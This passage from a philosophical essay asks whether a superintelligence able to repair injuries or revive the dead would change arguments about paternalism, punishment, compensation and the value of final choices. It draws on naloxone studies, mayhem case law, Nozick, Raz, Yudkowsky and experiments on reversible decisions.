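| 0.7 | 10.1 | Override, narrowly | 17.4 | Override |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | Permit | 13.8 | Override |
| 0.99 | 1.8 | Permit | 12.2 | Override |
| 1 | 1.5 | Permit | 12 | Override |

All these numbers are assumptions. Nobody knows what r would be. It has to account for technical failure, the chance that whoever controls the restoration refuses to carry it out and, for recovery from a backup, the chance that the person who wakes is not the one who was lost.

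It also matters whose values are used to set the other numbers. Ten defends Mill against people who think mountaineering is worth its risks but driving without a seat belt is not. Some drivers may hate seat belts much more than their critics imagine, and people tend to assume that others get little pleasure from activities they themselves disapprove of. An official who sets the interim loss at 40 because he himself would find it unbearable may be judging the man by the wrong standard.

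A soft paternalist would reject the calculation if the man's choice is voluntary enough. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) quotes Feinberg's view that a person's sovereignty over his own life is "an all or nothing concept". On this view, the state may not coerce him for his own good, however large the harm and however slight the coercion needed to prevent it. A soft paternalist would therefore let the man voluntarily take the drug even when r is zero and the expected loss is 30.

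But a soft paternalist could still use the formula to decide how carefully to examine the man's choice. Here m would be the chance that the choice is less voluntary than it looks, and the 10 would be the burden of a long examination. A long examination is worth the trouble if a mistaken judgment would probably lead to a permanent loss, but a few questions may be enough if the loss would be quickly and reliably undone.

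### What the argument leaves standing

The permissive argument removes only one reason for caution, and environmental law shows that there can be others. The Rio Declaration of 1992 calls for precautions against "serious or irreversible damage", so serious damage qualifies even if it is reversible. Sunstein also proposed a separate principle for catastrophic harms, partly because people sometimes underestimate how much even unlikely catastrophes should count.

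Feinberg's rule about grave risks still applies in the same way. Suppose a man is about to put his hand in boiling oil to win a bet, and a superintelligence will heal the hand perfectly the next day. A bystander should still check that he is sober and knows the oil is hot. A hard paternalist might stop him even if he is sober and knows this, because a day of agony is bad even if the hand heals.

Restoration would still weaken the hard paternalist's case in many other situations, because the seriousness of a harm depends largely on how long it lasts. Arneson would save Tom, who wants to die over a rabbit, because Tom would be throwing away the opportunity of a life. If someone could and would revive Tom after a week, Tom would be throwing away only that week, along with whatever he suffered while dying, which is a much weaker reason to hold him down. The permissive argument therefore applies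 even when people worry about more than correcting mistakes, but it doesn't cover suffering that comes before the restoration.

Repeated mistakes are another difficulty. A man who can be revived after a fatal overdose may overdose every month. If each overdose carries an interim loss of 5, twenty of them add up to as much as one permanent loss of 100. Pérez Salazar reports Arneson's objection that Mill's liberty may be unfair, because people who choose well gain from it while people who choose badly end up even worse off. Restoration would limit the loss from any one bad choice, but the people who choose badly would still bear most of the interim losses. Someone who wanted to step in before the twentieth overdose could give this uneven burden as a reason without claiming that the overdose was irreversible.

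### Whether people take more risks when rescue is assured

The formula also treats the number of risky choices as fixed. People who know that someone can rescue them may take more risks. Public-health researchers call this risk compensation, and economists call it moral hazard, a term from insurance. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* gives the example of a homeowner who leaves a leak unrepaired because the insurer will pay for any serious damage.

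Taking more risks is sometimes reasonable. A climber who tries a harder route because a rescue team is nearby may gain something she values, and part of the case for permitting more is that people could make such choices. The homeowner's neglect is worse because the insurer pays for the damage. Extra risk-taking counts against the argument when people's judgment gets worse, or when others bear the cost of restoring them.

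Some of the best evidence comes from naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, often within minutes. Many American states have passed laws to make it easier to get. In a working paper, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), Doleac and Mukherjee reported that wider access had led to more opioid-related emergency visits and theft without reducing deaths overall, and that deaths in the Midwest had risen by 14 per cent. In the published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), they used the different timing of the states' laws as a natural experiment and again found more emergency visits and theft, and no measurable net reduction in deaths.

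They favoured the explanation that naloxone made each use of opioids safer but encouraged riskier use. For example, if naloxone cut the risk of death from each use by a fifth and people used opioids a quarter more often, the number of deaths would stay the same. But emergency visits are an ambiguous measure of drug use, because someone who would have died at home may survive to reach a hospital.

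Alexeev (2026) re-examined the study and found that the origin of its Google search data could not be verified, some laws were misdated, and its statistical tests were invalid. According to Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction, Alexeev also found that hospital data were missing for some quarters in fifteen states, and that recorded opioid-related thefts were close to zero in 2015. Alexeev then used a triple-difference design, which typically compares changes in places with and without a new law, then subtracts the changes in a group that the law should not affect. On the corrected data, naloxone laws did not increase emergency admissions for opioids. This removes the main support for the claim that the laws encourage drug use, although it doesn't show how many deaths they prevent.

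Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, looked at individual drug users instead of states. They analysed 933 interviews with 189 people in Melbourne who injected drugs and had received naloxone and training in how to use it. They compared each person's behaviour before and after the training, adjusting for changes in things like housing, income and drug treatment. They found no clear change in how often people injected, which was 0.91 times as often after the training as before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). They also found no clear change in how often people used drugs alone, which makes an overdose more dangerous.

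The interval includes a rise of up to 20 per cent, but even a rise that large would cancel the benefit only if naloxone cut the risk of death from each injection by less than about a sixth. The study relied on people's reports of their own drug use, but people mostly carry naloxone to revive others, so it might have missed a change in their friends' behaviour. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues also cite a review by Tse and colleagues of five earlier studies. None found that people used more heroin after receiving naloxone, though few had controlled for other differences.

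Other research reaches similar conclusions. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, which compared death rates before and after pharmacists could supply naloxone under a general authorisation, supported wider access and found no sign of moral hazard. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* cites observational studies in which overdose deaths fell in communities that trained people and gave them naloxone, and argues that any increase in risky behaviour must have been smaller than the benefit. Overall, the evidence makes substantial risk compensation unlikely but can't rule out a small amount.

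The implications for a superintelligence are less clear, because being revived with naloxone is very unpleasant. In the interview study *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, people who had been revived with it by others described vomiting, pain all over the body and other symptoms of severe withdrawal. One called it the worst pain he had ever felt. They said they would go to great lengths to avoid naloxone, but would still want it if they overdosed. They all denied taking more risks because it was available, though some suspected that other people did. If the unpleasantness keeps people careful, painless restoration might make them much less careful.

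A painless restoration would also reduce the harm from each mistake. In the memory-drug example, with an interim loss of 5 and a restoration that works 99 per cent of the time, the expected loss from each choice falls from 30 to about 1.8. People would have to make the choice about seventeen times as often for their total losses to match those without restoration. With an interim loss of 40, two and a half times as often would be enough, but people who expected to suffer that much would have more reason to be careful.

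## The case that undoing a harm does not erase it

In the memory-drug example, quick and reliable restoration reduces the expected loss from a mistake to almost nothing. But suppose a man breaks a stranger's jaw and then pays a superintelligence to mend it perfectly within the hour. The stranger was still in pain for that hour and lost her evening, and he still had no right to hit her. Pugh set aside the unchangeable past as trivial in medicine, but it matters when judging whether the man did wrong.

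The permissive argument already includes the woman's pain and lost evening as interim loss. It leaves out the violation of her rights, which may be just as serious even if her jaw heals quickly. Anyone who would punish the man as well as make him pay compensation must have a reason besides the lasting damage.

### Injuries that surgeons can repair

Mayhem is the crime of maiming or disfiguring someone. According to the California Court of Appeal in *Goodman v. Superior Court* (1978), early English law applied it only to injuries that made the victim less able to fight. The Coventry Act of 1670 extended the crime to disfigurement after Sir John Coventry's enemies slit his nose in revenge for insults he had made in Parliament. Under that Act and the American statutes derived from it, courts treated disfigurement alone as mayhem only if it was permanent. In New Mexico, for example, a cut lip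 that needed several stitches but would heal without serious scarring was not mayhem.

This requirement caused few problems when surgeons could do little to repair a badly injured face, but by the 1990s they could do much more. In *People v. Hill* (1994), a California Court of Appeal case, Kenneth Gordon was leaving a parking space when his car tapped the bumper of the car behind. That car's driver, Marlowe Hill, had been drinking heavily. Witnesses saw Hill hit Gordon in the face through the open window, pull him out, and stamp on his face as he lay apparently unconscious.

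The attack separated the middle third of Gordon's face from his skull. Surgeons held the bones together with metal plates and wires, and rebuilt the support for his left eye with bone from his hip. He regained about 90 per cent of his vision and could read and drive. But he had double and triple vision, needed eye drops regularly, and had so little feeling in his upper lip that he might bite or burn it. The surgeons planned further operations on his nose and tear duct. His doctor hoped that after these, people would have to look very closely to see any difference.

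The trial judge had told the jury that an injury could count as mayhem even if doctors might be able to alleviate it. Hill appealed his conviction, arguing that the instruction kept the jury from considering whether the disfigurement was permanent. The appeal judges thought Gordon's injuries were permanent in any reasonable sense, and they also rejected Hill's argument in principle.

The judges reasoned that punishment should match the gravity of the act and the injuries it causes, and that better surgery does not make an attacker less to blame. If Hill were right, someone who mutilated another person might escape punishment for mayhem because extraordinary medical efforts might one day improve the victim's appearance. The judges also thought it unfair that two attackers who did exactly the same thing could receive different verdicts because one victim had better medical care. They acknowledged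 that in mayhem cases the word "permanent" could "no longer be applied in its literal sense". They upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentence, because the trial judge had increased the original one for serious injury, which is already part of the crime.

The argument about medical care is weaker than it looks, because the law does sometimes let guilt depend on medical care. If two men stab their victims in the same way and only one victim reaches a good hospital in time, one man may be charged with murder and the other with attempted murder. A defender of the decision could answer that the hospital prevented a death, whereas Gordon's surgeons repaired an injury Hill had already inflicted. Reviving a murdered woman would be more like repairing Gordon's face, at least if she had really died.

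In an earlier case, *Lamb v. Cree* (1970), Shirley Cree had bitten off part of Mary Ann McInnis's ear during a fight. When McInnis screamed that a piece was missing, Cree told her to "go to the doctor and get it sewed". A plastic surgeon replaced the piece, leaving only slight disfigurement. A lower court released Cree because she had not bitten off enough to disfigure McInnis permanently. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the decision, saying a surgeon's skill should not give people a licence to maim. It also treated Cree's remark about the doctor as evidence of malice.

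But this decision only allowed the case to go to trial. Nevada's statute required a permanent injury for a maiming conviction, so a jury might still have convicted Cree only of a lesser offence.

California's courts went further. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Newby* (2008) concerned William Newby, who had kicked his fiancée in the face with steel-toed boots after she told him she was leaving. Surgeons put a titanium plate in her nose and used lasers to lighten her scars. The jury convicted Newby of aggravated mayhem, which requires intent to maim and can carry a life sentence. He pointed out that the aggravated mayhem statute, unlike the one in Hill's case, contains the word "permanent". The court replied that "permanent" does not have to mean irreparable. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 801* (2025), a standard jury instruction, still lets judges tell jurors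 this.

The law therefore treats healing differently from repair. An attacker benefits if his victim's lip heals naturally, but not if a surgeon has to rebuild it. This distinction is easy to apply while repair is difficult, painful and uncertain. If a superintelligence repaired every wound automatically, it would be harder to say whether a broken nose was a permanent injury that was repaired or a temporary one that healed. But the attacker would still be guilty of assault, which does not require a lasting injury. The jury also convicted Hill of assault.

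Under section 513 of the California Penal Code, a judge may reduce an embezzler's punishment if he voluntarily returns the money before he is formally charged. But under section 512, intending to return the money is not a defense. In *People v. Sisuphan* (2010), published on FindLaw, an appeal court applied this rule to a man who had taken almost $30,000 from his employer's safe.

An embezzler who returns the money has done something to make up for his crime. He would deserve no credit for that if an insurer had repaid his employer instead. Likewise, an attacker would deserve no credit if a superintelligence healed his victim, unless he had arranged or paid for the healing himself.

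### Why not allow any harm that someone later makes good?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) raised a more general question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He described each person's rights as a boundary around them. Breaking someone's arm crosses that boundary, and so does taking her car without asking. Nozick asked why the law should prohibit such acts instead of allowing them as long as the offender fully compensates the victim, leaving her no worse off than she would have been otherwise.

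One difficulty is that offenders do not always get caught. Let p be the chance of being caught and G what the offender gains by getting away with the act. If he is caught, he has to pay compensation C, bear the personal cost D of arrest and trial, and pay the expenses E of catching and trying him. Nozick observed that the prospects for deterrence look poor if

p(C + D + E) < (1 − p)G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assault is worth 1,000 to the attacker, that C is 1,000, and that D and E add up to 500. If the police catch one attacker in four, his expected cost is 375 and his expected gain is 750, so having to pay compensation will not deter him. If a superintelligence healed the victim for free and this reduced C to 100, his expected cost would fall to 150. Free restoration could therefore increase the need for punishment.

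Compensating the victim afterward also deprives her of a chance to bargain. Suppose a man would pay up to $50,000 to use a woman's house for a week, and she would accept anything over $5,000. If he has to ask, they might agree on $25,000. If he can move in while she is away and pay full compensation later, he owes her only $5,000 and keeps the remaining $45,000 of benefit.

Nozick found the argument from fear more interesting. A man who hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and received 2,000 dollars may think that person was lucky. But if someone told him, "I may break your arm in the next month, and if I do I'll pay you 2,000 dollars," he would probably spend the month jumping at noises. An attacker could compensate his victims for their fear, but people he never attacked would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate them. Some acts, such as taking a car and paying for it later,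 need not cause this kind of fear, but Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in preventing those that do.

Nozick was not sure how deep this explanation went. If a man thinks he would be better off with a broken arm and a large payment than with neither, his fear is puzzling. He might be afraid even if a machine would break the arm and do nothing worse. Nozick suggested that people fear the painful part of a package even when they welcome the whole. But he conceded that people who had grown up with frequent, random attacks might learn to tolerate the risk, in which case fear would not be a very deep reason for prohibiting the attacks.

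Nozick also objected that a system that allows harm as long as compensation is paid afterwards uses people as means. They would know that others could upset their plans at any time, whether they agreed or not. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) connects this objection with his view that people have separate lives to lead. On this view, using someone as a tool fails to respect the fact that "his is the only life he has".

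Nozick did not want to prohibit every act done without prior consent, because it is sometimes impossible or extremely expensive to find out who will be affected and ask them. He thought compensation might be enough in some of these cases if the act did not cause fear, but he admitted he had no precise rule for deciding which cases.

### Killing someone who will be revived

Suppose a man kills his sleeping neighbour at midnight because her snoring keeps him awake. She feels nothing. A superintelligence revives her at seven the next morning in perfect health, and he pays her generously. She would have slept until seven anyway, so she loses almost nothing while she is dead.

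Other people in the building would be frightened when they heard about it, with good reason if revival sometimes failed or if whoever controlled it might refuse to carry it out. But if such killings were common and everyone always woke up unharmed, people might eventually worry about them as little as Nozick would worry about his car. The argument from fear would then be much weaker.

The objection to using people would still stand. The man interrupted his neighbour's life for his own convenience, without asking her. Reviving her would mean that he hadn't ended her life for good, but it was still hers, and he had no right to interrupt it. Surgeons who stop a patient's heart during an operation and restart it afterwards do not wrong her, because she has agreed. The neighbour had not agreed, and nothing that happened in the morning could change that, even if she forgave him.

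It is less clear that he should receive the same punishment as a murderer. The California judges thought punishment should reflect both the act and the resulting injuries. A murderer today usually intends to end someone's life, while this man intended to interrupt one for seven hours and knew that it would resume. His act seems closer to drugging or imprisoning her. If he had thought that nobody could revive her, he would have intended what an ordinary murderer intends, and her revival would not count in his favor. A wrong can therefore be less serious, though still wrong, when the harm can be reliably undone, particularly if the wrongdoer knows this in advance.

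### Punishing the innocent

Davis (1984), in *Is the Death Penalty Irrevocable?*, argued that the difference between wrongful imprisonment and wrongful execution is less sharp than opponents of the death penalty often suggest. They argue that courts make mistakes, and can release an innocent prisoner but cannot bring back someone the state has executed. Davis replied that nobody can give a released prisoner the life he would have had outside, and that the state can still clear the name of an innocent man it has executed and compensate his estate.

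Yost (2011), in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment*, explains that Davis distinguishes two standards of revocability. A punishment is absolutely revocable if the state can return the person to exactly his condition before it. No serious punishment meets this standard. A punishment is substantially revocable if the state can compensate him well enough that he would think the punishment had been worth it, or at least if the state does all it can to compensate him and that is a substantial amount. Davis thinks even execution can meet this standard, because a person's interests can be advanced after his death.

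Yost gives the example of a father who works two factory jobs so that his daughter can go to college, and who is already dying of an incurable disease. The state executes him for a murder he did not commit, then discovers its mistake. It announces his innocence everywhere and gives his daughter a million dollars. If he cared most about her future, he might have accepted this exchange. Some philosophers object that a dead man cannot benefit from anything. Yost thinks this depends on what it means to harm or benefit someone, which remains an open question.

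Davis still saw a difference between execution and prison, because execution leaves less time to discover a mistake and allows less complete compensation for it. He therefore suggested a more modest argument against the death penalty: all else equal, fallible people should not choose a punishment that makes errors harder to correct.

Yost thinks execution differs more fundamentally. Compensation alone does not revoke a punishment, since a state could pay an innocent prisoner a fortune and still keep him in his cell. To revoke it, the state must also give him back control of his life. It cannot do this for someone it has executed, "at least until technological advances enable us to raise the dead".

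A superintelligence that could revive people would meet Yost's condition. It would also resolve much of Davis's worry about time, since a court could correct its mistake for as long as revival remained possible. But execution would still not be absolutely revocable. Suppose the state executes an innocent man at thirty and revives him twenty years later, when it finds the real murderer. No court could give him back the childhood of his children that he missed.

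A man wrongly imprisoned for the same twenty years would have missed it too. He would also have spent those years in a cell and come out at fifty. If the executed man were still physically thirty, he would have most of his adult life ahead of him. In this respect, an execution that the state later reversed could harm an innocent man less than a long prison sentence. That would not excuse the execution, and the executed man would still have a claim to compensation.

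### Restored landscapes and revived species

Gordon's surgeons repaired the face that Hill had injured. Developers who promise to restore a landscape may offer something different, because much of the restored landscape will be new. In *Faking Nature*, Robert Elliot (1982) objected to what he called the restoration thesis, the idea that environmental engineers can restore all the value of a natural area. He compared a restored landscape to a faked work of art and argued that no technique, however good, can reproduce the value that the original had because of its origin. Sunstein's wild river is a similar case.

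Hettinger explains an awkward consequence of the restoration thesis in *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature*: if a restored area were as good as the original, it would be irrational to leave the original alone instead of using it and then restoring it. Elliot noted that developers often promise restoration to weaken the case for conservation. He mentioned sand mining, forest clearing and road building, and thought such promises usually did little to repair the damage.

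Katz (2018), in *Replacement and irreversibility*, argues that even God cannot restore and replace what has been destroyed, citing the Book of Job. Job's ten children die and he later has ten more, but the new children are no substitute for the ones he lost. However, this argument is against replacement, so it would not apply if someone could bring back the first ten.

Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects Elliot's comparison of ecological restoration to forgery. He thinks some restoration is more like repairing a damaged painting than faking a new one. He calls restoration malicious if people use it to justify harming nature, and benevolent if they do not. Volunteers who replant a hillside that someone else ruined are not pretending that the damage was acceptable. In a later paper, Light accepts Elliot and Katz's sharp distinction between nature and culture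 for the sake of argument, but argues that it still does not justify their criticism of restoration.

Light's distinction explains why people can welcome restoration and still object to a promise of it. Gordon's surgeons helped him, and nobody would criticise them for not restoring his face exactly. But if Hill had cited the hospital as a reason he was free to attack, he would have been reasoning like the developers.

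A similar dispute arose in the United States in April 2025, when Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had edited the genes of grey wolf cells and produced three pups. Doug Burgum, the Secretary of the Interior, whose department helps protect endangered species, welcomed the news. He complained that species rarely leave the endangered list and suggested that de-extinction could become a foundation of conservation. He also told his staff that people distressed about losing a species now had an opportunity to bring it back.

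Canid specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature replied that the pups were neither dire wolves nor suitable substitutes for them. They added that a species remains extinct even if people produce animals with some of its features. Colossal's chief scientist later described the pups as grey wolves with twenty genetic edits.

This reply concerns what the technology had achieved, so a superintelligence that could recreate a species exactly might answer it. Elliot's objection would remain, because the new animals would not belong to the population that had survived in the wild until people destroyed it. Someone who cares only about having dire wolves in the world might not mind this difference. But the animals that died when the species disappeared would still have been harmed, even if someone recreated the species.

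Elliot's argument has little bearing on ordinary healing. A woman whose broken jaw mends keeps her history, with the injury and recovery added to it. The argument could matter more if someone restored her from a backup, since it would be less obvious that she was the same woman.

### Harm to others and harm to oneself

The argument about rights is strong when one person harms another, but it does not apply in the same way when people harm themselves. Nozick wrote that voluntary consent "opens the border". He thought a person may do anything to himself unless he has an obligation to someone else not to. Nor did he think that fear could justify interference. Someone who worries that he might foolishly agree to something can arrange in advance to prevent it, and Nozick did not think other people should have to give up their freedom because of that worry.

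The pain and the lost time remain after a harm is undone. A man who puts his hand in boiling oil is in agony even if someone later restores him from a backup made that morning and he remembers none of it. The interim loss in the formula should therefore include suffering he has forgotten.

The mayhem cases do not provide a further reason to stop him. Those judges were deciding how much to blame someone for harm he had already done to another person, which is a separate question from whether to prevent an act. A bystander may pull a man off Mill's unsafe bridge without blaming him, and a climber's wife may blame her husband for frightening their children without thinking that anyone should have locked him in the house. The principle that repair does not reduce an attacker's guilt cannot show that others should prevent self-harm, because a man who knowingly harms only himself has not attacked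 anybody.

The principle does matter to people who help someone carry out a choice. If the surgeon had misunderstood the 22-year-old woman and she had not agreed to be sterilised, he would have cut into her body without permission, and restoring her fertility would not change that. This gives him a reason to make sure of her consent that does not apply to a bystander who merely lets her go to the hospital.

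## The case that people need some choices to be final

Some people think permanence can be part of what makes a choice worth having. On this view, a wedding matters partly because the couple are committing to each other for life, and a climb matters partly because the climber could die. If a superintelligence could undo everything, such choices would therefore lose some of their value, even if it never restored anyone against their will.

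### Choices that shape a life

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people need some options with lasting and pervasive consequences as well as trivial ones. He thought autonomous people partly author their own lives, which requires an adequate range of options. In one of his examples, a man falls into a pit and can never get out. The man has enough food, and he can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear, but none of these choices matters much. Raz thought people should have a say in their occupation and their friends, as well as in when to comb their hair.

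If a superintelligence automatically undid the results of every choice, everyone would be in a similar position to the man in the pit. Someone could train as a surgeon or start drinking heavily, and a month later he would wake up as he was before. But if it restored people only when they asked, the surgeon could remain a surgeon for as long as he liked, and his choice would affect where he lived, whom he met and what he thought about. Raz requires that consequences can last, and they can last simply because nobody wants to undo them. Friendship, one of Raz's own examples, can last even though friends can part at any time. Raz's claim is therefore a strong objection to automatic restoration but a weak one to restoration on request.

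The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit made irreversibility part of her definition of big decisions. In her 2006 essay *Big Decisions*, she suggested that decision theory works only for ordinary decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. She called one kind of big decision "opting". As Ben-Menahem (2020) explains in *Changing one's mind*, a person who opts makes a transformative and irreversible choice in full awareness, and the rejected alternative "casts a lingering shadow".

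Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends who were parents. Eventually he had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. The decision was a mistake by his old standards but a success by his new ones. She saw no neutral way to decide which standards should count, and called opting "a gamble on one's future self".

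Ben-Menahem thinks she exaggerated the difficulty. People do criticise their own deepest commitments, often because they dislike where those commitments have led. Many people became disillusioned with communism or with life on a kibbutz in this way. If so, people can learn from big decisions, and the ability to reverse them would be useful.

Irreversibility also may not be what makes these decisions big. Sunstein lists becoming a monk, changing nationality, having a child and getting divorced as choices that might alter what a person cares about most. Monks sometimes leave the monastery, and divorced couples sometimes remarry. Only having a child is plainly irreversible, but all four can change a person's values, which makes them hard to evaluate beforehand.

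This change in values would probably also make many big decisions last even if technology could reverse them, because the people who made them would no longer want to go back. Suppose a superintelligence could turn the new father back into the man he was before he had a child. He would have to ask for this, and he is now a happy father who does not want it. An old friend might want it on his behalf, but granting the friend's wish would override the father. Ullmann-Margalit treats irreversibility as a problem for rational choice and does not claim that it makes a choice better.

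### Vows, promises and contracts

Promises seem to need finality more than other choices do, but the person who receives a promise can still undo it. If a man promises to drive his neighbour to hospital on Tuesday, she can release him, but he cannot cancel the promise just by changing his mind. That makes the promise useful, because she can turn down other offers. Even perpetual religious vows are not strictly irrevocable, since the Church can release a Catholic monk from his vows, although he cannot release himself.

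Restoration does not usually release anyone from a promise either. Suppose a man has vowed to care for his wife through an incurable illness, and a superintelligence then cures her. He is still bound by his vow, but he has less to do to keep it. The couple may lose an occasion for devotion, but nobody would keep her ill to preserve it.

In *The Limits of State Action*, written in the early 1790s, the Prussian philosopher and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt wanted the state to enforce ordinary agreements about property. This makes sense because buyers cannot plan around a sale they cannot rely on. But Humboldt thought that agreements involving personal services or relationships should be legally binding only for a limited time. He argued that marriage fails in its purpose unless both partners' feelings are in harmony with it, so either of them should be able to end it without giving a reason.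 Mill, who was also suspicious of perpetual engagements, cited this view in *On Liberty*.

A man who sells his house for good gives up one possession and can buy another, whereas a man who marries for life commits feelings he may not have in twenty years. Humboldt's distinction is awkward for people who value finality, because they value it most in love, faith and mortal danger, where Humboldt thought the law should bind people least. They can reply that Humboldt objected to legal compulsion, and that a couple may still make a lifelong vow and keep it. That is true, but a couple who stay together for fifty years while free to divorce have kept their vow without a court's help, and that freedom may make their staying mean more.

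The case for finality is strongest when a person wants protection from her own later wishes. A gambler may ask a casino to ban her for life because she expects to beg to come back. The ban would be useless to her if the casino lifted it whenever she asked. It might not need to be irreversible, though, since a ban that took a year to lift could outlast most cravings.

### Living with a reliable rescuer

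A different worry is that people would no longer run their own lives. The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Free to Optimize* (2009), an essay about how a superintelligence should help people. Yudkowsky begins with courts, which follow earlier decisions even when later judges might know better. The standard reason is that people can plan their affairs only if they can predict what the courts will do. On this view, the law exists to provide a stable setting in which people can improve their own futures, not to make the world perfect.

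Yudkowsky sees two dangers in help from someone much more powerful. The help may be so strong that the outcome no longer depends on what the person does. Or people may believe it is so reliable that they stop using their own strength, as some children do when their parents give them a hundred-million-dollar trust fund. The naloxone studies looked for a similar effect, but they measured whether people took more risks, while Yudkowsky is mainly concerned that people will make less effort.

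Since the second danger depends on what people believe, a superintelligence might try to avoid it by falsely saying that it would never rescue anyone, then rescuing people when things went badly. Yudkowsky rejects this because people care about more than their own states of mind. Someone who wants a love affair with another conscious being does not want a puppet that only seems conscious. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to steer his own life, and would not be satisfied with falsely believing that he did. If a superintelligence secretly made a backup of a climber who had refused one, her experience of the climb would be the same, but she would not have what she wanted.

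The first danger is harder to see, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with money. An AI predicts that a man will earn $999,750 by himself. It wants him to have at least a million, so it gives him $250. He seems to have earned 99.975 per cent of the total. But if he were going to do nothing, the AI would predict that too and give him the whole million, so he would end up with a million dollars whether he worked or not.

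Now suppose the AI gives him a million dollars whatever he does, and he earns $999,750 as before, so he ends up with $1,999,750. This AI has given him 4,000 times as much, but Yudkowsky thinks it has interfered less, because every dollar the man earned made him a dollar richer.

Yudkowsky admits that this preference looks strange, because it seems to depend on how the AI reached its decision, even if the AI would have handed over the same $250 for another reason. One reader of the essay suggested a simpler version, in which the preference depends instead on what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less. This seems right, because the man can reasonably care whether his work makes a difference without knowing anything about the AI's reasoning.

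A superintelligence that revived everyone within a week would resemble the AI that topped up the man's earnings. A climber would be alive the following month however carelessly she climbed. Her skill could still spare her pain and a lost week, but her survival would no longer depend on it. If the superintelligence revived only people who had asked, her survival would again depend partly on her choices. But if she asked, it would depend more on her request than on her climbing, so she would have to decline revival if she wanted her skill to keep her alive.

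Yudkowsky's solution, however, is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. He does not propose making death final. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they design aeroplanes to account for it rather than pray to it. A rule that anyone who has asked for revival will be revived after a week could be just as predictable. The essay is therefore a better argument against a rescuer who decides each case as it arises than against restoration itself.

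Iain M. Banks's novel *Look to Windward* (2000) imagines people living with this kind of choice in the Culture, a rich society run mostly by immensely capable artificial minds. Some of its citizens raft on lava for fun. Some have backups, and others deliberately go without, so an accident would kill them for good. A novel can't show that those without backups get more out of the trip, but this one does show how the two groups could share a raft, since a rafter who wants to risk everything doesn't need the others to give up their backups.

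### Whether people are happier when they cannot change their minds

Psychologists have studied a more modest claim, that people are more satisfied with choices they cannot take back. For *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Gilbert and Ebert recruited 64 Harvard students for a photography course. Each student photographed twelve scenes meaningful to them and made prints of two. They then kept one print and gave up the other, supposedly for a collection in England. The experimenter told some students they could swap the prints during the next few days, and told the others their choice was final. Some students predicted how much they would like their print, compared with the other one, after four days. Others reported how much they actually liked it.

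The researchers excluded nine students, mostly for returning a questionnaire too late. The 30 who made predictions expected that being able to swap would make no difference. Among the 25 who reported their actual feelings, those whose choice was final grew fonder of their print than those who could swap (p = 0.03, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if there were no real effect). Only one student had asked to swap. The gap remained about a week later, when nobody could still swap, though the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.06).

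Students in the first experiment knew before choosing whether they could swap, so those who could not might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment with 60 students, who ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. They learned whether they could exchange the poster only after choosing it. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster an average of 0.7 places higher than before, while those who could exchange theirs ranked it about the same. In a third study, 89 students read a description of this experiment and said which group they would rather join. Two-thirds chose the group that could exchange the poster, which had been the less satisfied group.

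Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people try to change an outcome they dislike, and change their view of it only when that fails. For example, someone who can still return a small sports car keeps noticing that it is cramped, while someone who has to keep it decides that it feels like a space capsule.

Later experiments mostly support this account. *Reversible decisions* (2013) found that after a final choice, the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one came to mind more easily, while reversible choices tended to have the opposite effect. In *Keeping one's options open* (2011), people who could still change their minds had less working memory available and felt more regret, apparently because they were still thinking about the alternatives. In *Spoilt for choice* (Hafner, White and Handley, 2012), people who expected to be able to change their choice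 of drawing implements thought more about what might have been, but only when they had no other demanding mental task.

People are probably less satisfied with some modest choices when they can reverse them, but the size of this effect is uncertain. In their review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, Bullens and Harreveld (2016) concluded that research had "unequivocally" shown that reversible decisions leave people less satisfied, which was too strong, or at least soon became so. For *Virtual Choice Architecture and Online Dating*, D'Angelo (2017) recruited 152 students to choose a possible date from what they believed was a new dating site, and analysed the answers of 99. Being able to change the choice a week later made no difference to satisfaction by itself. The least satisfied students were those who could change their choice and had also picked from 24 profiles instead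 of six. The photography study's main result came from only 25 people, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication with the analysis fixed in advance.

It is even less certain for large choices. Gilbert and Ebert cite the psychologist David Myers, who noted that satisfaction with marriage in the United States had fallen every year for 25 years, even though easier divorce should have raised the average by letting the unhappiest couples leave. Myers suggested that satisfaction may have fallen because people now see marriage as something they can change. But much else about marriage changed over those years, including what people expected of it. The figures also exclude people who were better off because they could divorce.

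The experiments have little bearing on death. The students chose between two pictures they liked and could get used to their choice afterwards, which a person who has died can't do. People can adapt to a permanent injury, and a man with a broken neck may make his peace with paralysis partly because he has no alternative. News of a cure might disturb that peace, but this would be a very poor reason to withhold the cure. Gilbert and Ebert also accept that being able to change one's mind is valuable when people know little about what they are choosing and could make a dreadful mistake, as with a home, a job or a marriage partner.

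The costs found in these experiments may also be easier to avoid than they look. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?* says that people rarely use the option to reverse a decision. Its author, who worked on some of the experiments, advises readers to finalise their decisions quickly. People can often do this themselves, for example by throwing away a receipt.

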